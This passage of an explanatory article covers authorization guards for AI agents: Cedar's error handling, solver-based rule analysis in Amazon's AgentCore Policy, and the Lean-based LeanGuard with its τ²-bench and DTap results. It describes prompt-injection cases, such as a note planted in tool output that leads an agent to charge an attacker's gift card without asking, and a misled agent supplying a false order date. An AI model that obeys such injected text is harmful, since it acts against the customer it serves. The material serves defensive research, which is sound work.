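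It matters whether revocation is a condition of the permit rule or a separate forbid rule. According to Disselkoen and colleagues, Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation causes an error. If the record `dana-1` is missing, the permit rule above causes an error, no permit applies and the engine refuses the refund. Suppose the author had instead left revocation out of the permit rule and written a second rule:

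```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { Grant::"dana-1".revoked };
```

If the record is missing, Cedar now ignores the forbid rule, and the permit rule allows the refund. The first theorem still holds, because a rule that causes an error doesn't count as applying. The validator doesn't prevent this either, because its guarantee assumes that the data contains every record the rules refer to.

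### Questions for a solver

Cedar's tools can evaluate a single request or analyse all possible requests at once. For the analysis, they translate the rules into a logical formula in which the request and the data are unknowns. An SMT solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

| Question about the rules | What the solver looks for | Conclusion if there is none |
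|---|---|---|
| Do they refuse anything? | A refused request | They allow everything |
| Do they allow anything? | An allowed request | They refuse everything |
| Does the new version allow more than the old one? | A request that only the new version allows | The new version adds no permissions |

Torlak (2026) works through the second question in *SymCert*, using the example of an online learning platform. A rule permits every user to take introductory computer science courses. The solver finds a request that is allowed, in which a user called Alice takes a course called "Lean 101", so the rule doesn't refuse everything.

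The solver would find no request that the unconditional permit rule refuses. This would reveal an empty grant predicate without anyone having to choose a bad request, as they must when writing a rejection lemma.

The first question would not reveal a missing expiry condition. To find one, an author could compare Dana's rule with one that allows every refund before 15:00. If the solver finds a request that only Dana's rule allows, such as agent A's refund at 15:10, the expiry condition is missing or wrong. The comparison covers every possible time, but an author has to think of making it.

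By 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that the translation into formulas is correct, and Lean proofs were under way. Amazon released the analysis tools as open source in June 2025, according to AWS News' *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025). Torlak, who works for Amazon, now reports Lean proofs for the translation and for five analyses that an Amazon service uses. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation. They assume that the solver is correct. Amazon tests the production code for these analyses against the Lean versions.

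Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications and found possible mistakes in the rules for three of them. Each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, so a company could run such checks whenever somebody changes a rule.

### Over-permissive rules in Amazon's service for agents

Amazon uses Cedar in a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the rules and refuses it unless a rule permits it. In Amazon's own account, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the analysis finds these faults and changes:

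| Example | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|
| Permit a discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer has platinum status | The rule allows every discount |
| Permit a refund if the customer's status is both gold and platinum | The rule never allows anything |
| Permit gold customers' refunds under 100 dollars, but forbid gold and platinum customers' refunds under 500 | The forbid rule cancels the permit rule |
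| Block discounts on limited editions only for orders above 200 items, instead of for all orders | The new version is more permissive |

The last change adds a condition that narrows an exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the change look like a restriction.

A setting determines whether such a finding stops a rule. According to AWS's documentation page *Policy create and update*, the mode `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` rejects a rule if the analysis finds it too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective in combination with the existing rules. With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, the service checks only that the rule fits the declared tools and data types, so a rule that is always true can go into use. The gateway also has a `LOG_ONLY` mode, which, according to AWS, records decisions without enforcing them.

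A rule can pass the strict mode and still be far too broad. A refund rule with a ceiling of a million dollars passes because the solver finds a refused request above that amount, so the rule isn't always true. One of the toolkit's examples from AWS permits an agent called `refund-agent` to refund less than 500 dollars through one gateway. That rule limits the caller, the operation and the amount, but not the order, and it has no expiry.

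The source of each value matters too. AWS explains that a customer's status comes from the login token, which the model cannot change, while a tool's arguments come from the model. Another AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but reads that date from the tool's arguments. A misled agent could therefore obtain a refund for an old order by supplying a recent date, unless the shop's server checks the date against its own records.

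### LeanGuard: rules and evidence

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes such facts from the application's records. An adapter written for each application reads the database before every call and works out the facts the rules need. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, even if it states that the customer has approved.

LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. Permits and forbids work much as they do in Cedar, and requirements add conditions that must hold even if a permit applies. For a call with its evidence and history *c*, considering only the rules that apply:

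allowed(*c*) ⇔ (some permit holds for *c*) ∧ (every requirement holds for *c*) ∧ (no forbid holds for *c*) ∧ (no evaluation error)

Because of the last condition, LeanGuard refuses a request when a fact is missing. If Dana's revocation record were missing, LeanGuard would refuse the refund even if revocation were in a separate forbid rule. Cedar would allow the refund in that case.

Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it, or by allowing only one change to each order. LeanGuard records a call just before sending it, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation even if the reply is lost.

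The rules are ordinary Lean definitions, and LeanGuard runs them directly, which removes the gap that Amazon has to cover by testing Rust against Lean. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and history, LeanGuard's decisions match a separate logical definition of what the rules mean. Like Cedar's theorems, this one is about the engine, and it also holds for a policy whose only rule is a permit that is always true.

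Another of their theorems covers particular rules, those in the policy template for one of their benchmarks. The template requires a grant for every effect of a call. Each grant names a principal, a resource, an operation, a maximum amount and a period of validity, among other limits, and must match the effect exactly. The theorem states that every allowed call uses a reviewed tool, has a valid grant for each effect and, if it needs approval, has an unused confirmation. If somebody replaced the grant requirement with one that is always true, the theorem would no longer hold.

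### An exchange and a stranger's gift card

In the running example, a customer wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. An attacker has planted a note in a tool's output saying that the customer has already agreed and asking the agent to charge the difference to a gift card, which is part of the attacker's scheme and isn't on the customer's account. Without LeanGuard, the agent follows the note and makes the exchange without asking.

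LeanGuard rejects the call because the customer has not confirmed this exchange and the card isn't one of the account's payment methods. It returns the failed rules with a hint to ask the customer. The agent asks, the customer confirms on a screen the model cannot control, and LeanGuard allows the new call.

The confirmation applies only to that exact exchange and the current state of the order, and the agent can use it once.

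### The LeanGuard experiments

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They used 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, covering retail, airlines and telecoms, and 2,611 cases from DTap, a prompt-injection benchmark. For τ²-bench, they wrote 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

| Result | No guard | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
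| τ²-bench tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | Not tested | 12.5% |
| DTap direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | Not tested | 3.8% |

Without a guard, the agents on τ²-bench carried out at least 33 calls that broke the Lean rules and changed data. With LeanGuard, they carried out none, but this was guaranteed because the same rules decided which calls to block. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with LeanGuard, and the drop was statistically significant only when they received no reason for a refusal. In retail, however, completion fell by 7.9 percentage points even when they received reasons.

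Agents completed fewer harmless DTap tasks with LeanGuard mostly because of the permissions that Sankar and colleagues chose. The agents could read records but had no grants to write, so they could not book a trip or place a trade. In the medical cases, LeanGuard also refused to register the patient, which accounts for 992 of the 1,918 tasks that agents completed only without LeanGuard. The low attack rates therefore overstate how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that needs to write. Telecoms gives a fairer comparison because its harmless tasks rarely needed writes. Completion of those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

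In none of the 289 attacks that still succeeded did LeanGuard allow a call that changed data. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false diagnosis or a request for a customer's card details, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

Sankar and colleagues later replayed the τ²-bench runs in Lean and checked each of the rules' 1,613 refusals as a theorem. These rejection lemmas, which are about requests that agents actually made, show that the rules are far from empty, but they cover only the mistakes these models made in those runs.

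Changing the value of an argument might fix 252 of the refused calls. A search program in Lean found an acceptable change for 88 of them, with a proof that the rules allow the new call. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the experiments, so no agent has used its suggestions.

### The principal's wishes and the recorded facts

Suppose Dana approves refunds of up to 50 euros and a colleague types 500 into the rule. Cedar and LeanGuard would both enforce the limit of 500 correctly. Cedar's analysis could show that the new rule allows more than the old one, but only someone who knows what Dana wanted can tell whether that is a mistake.

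Both projects use language models to draft rules from ordinary text. Amazon's service then analyses the draft for rules that allow everything or nothing, but a ceiling of 500 would pass that check. Sankar and colleagues reviewed and corrected their drafts by hand, and acknowledge that their proofs cannot catch errors from this step. They also used a language model to look for breaches of the benchmark's original instructions, and it flagged 88 runs in which LeanGuard had given reasons for refusals. In some of these, the agent had broken an instruction that the Lean rules omitted, such as a limit on when to transfer a customer to a human. In others, the model was wrong. For example, it flagged LeanGuard for allowing roaming on 18 occasions, although this was correct because the records placed the phone abroad.

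The recorded facts can also be false. If Dana withdraws her permission at 14:10 but the shop's copy of the grant is still active at 14:20, Cedar allows the refund without violating any theorem about its engine. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records. One recorded approval left out the customer's limit on the payment, and LeanGuard accepted it as valid evidence.
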